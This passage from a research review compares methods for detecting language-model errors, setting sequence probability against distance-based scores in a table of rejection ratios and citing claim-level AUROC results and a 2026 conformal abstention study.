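| Dataset left out | Sequence probability | Combination trained on the same task | Combination trained on other tasks | Hybrid trained on other tasks |
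|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the regression did worse than sequence probability, so its weights had partly adapted to the task. The hybrid is safer, but on the first three datasets it almost equals sequence probability and gains nothing noticeable from distance. On at least SciQ and MMLU, however, distance carried information about errors that sequence probability lacked and that transferred between tasks. The training data for the MMLU test contained no multiple-choice questions, yet adding distance nearly doubled the rejection ratio. SAPLMA fell to −0.10 in the same test.

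The benefit was smaller in a test on single claims within longer texts, with Mistral 7B. Trained distance detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647, against 0.620 for the probability of the claim's tokens. A better probability score, which accounts for whether likely alternative words would change the claim's meaning, reached 0.716, and combining it with distance raised the AUROC to 0.750.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also combines distance with correctness labels. It measures each token's distance from correct predictions and from incorrect ones, then trains a calibrator on both distances and the model's own confidence. It tests whether the distances separate correct predictions from incorrect ones using factual questions and Gemma 3 4B.

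### The models tested so far

The language models in these tests of distance are all small, with at most 13 billion weights. The 2025 study used none above 9 billion because of limited computing resources. For the 2026 benchmark, Agnimo and colleagues used three models from 2023 because they needed human labels for false statements, and their dataset had these labels only for answers from a fixed set of models.

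Larger models may behave differently, but outside researchers can compute these distances only if a developer releases the model's weights or features. Vashurin and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, but could apply only scores that work from its generated text. Only the developers of the most capable commercial models could repeat the comparison between distance and sequence probability in full on those models.
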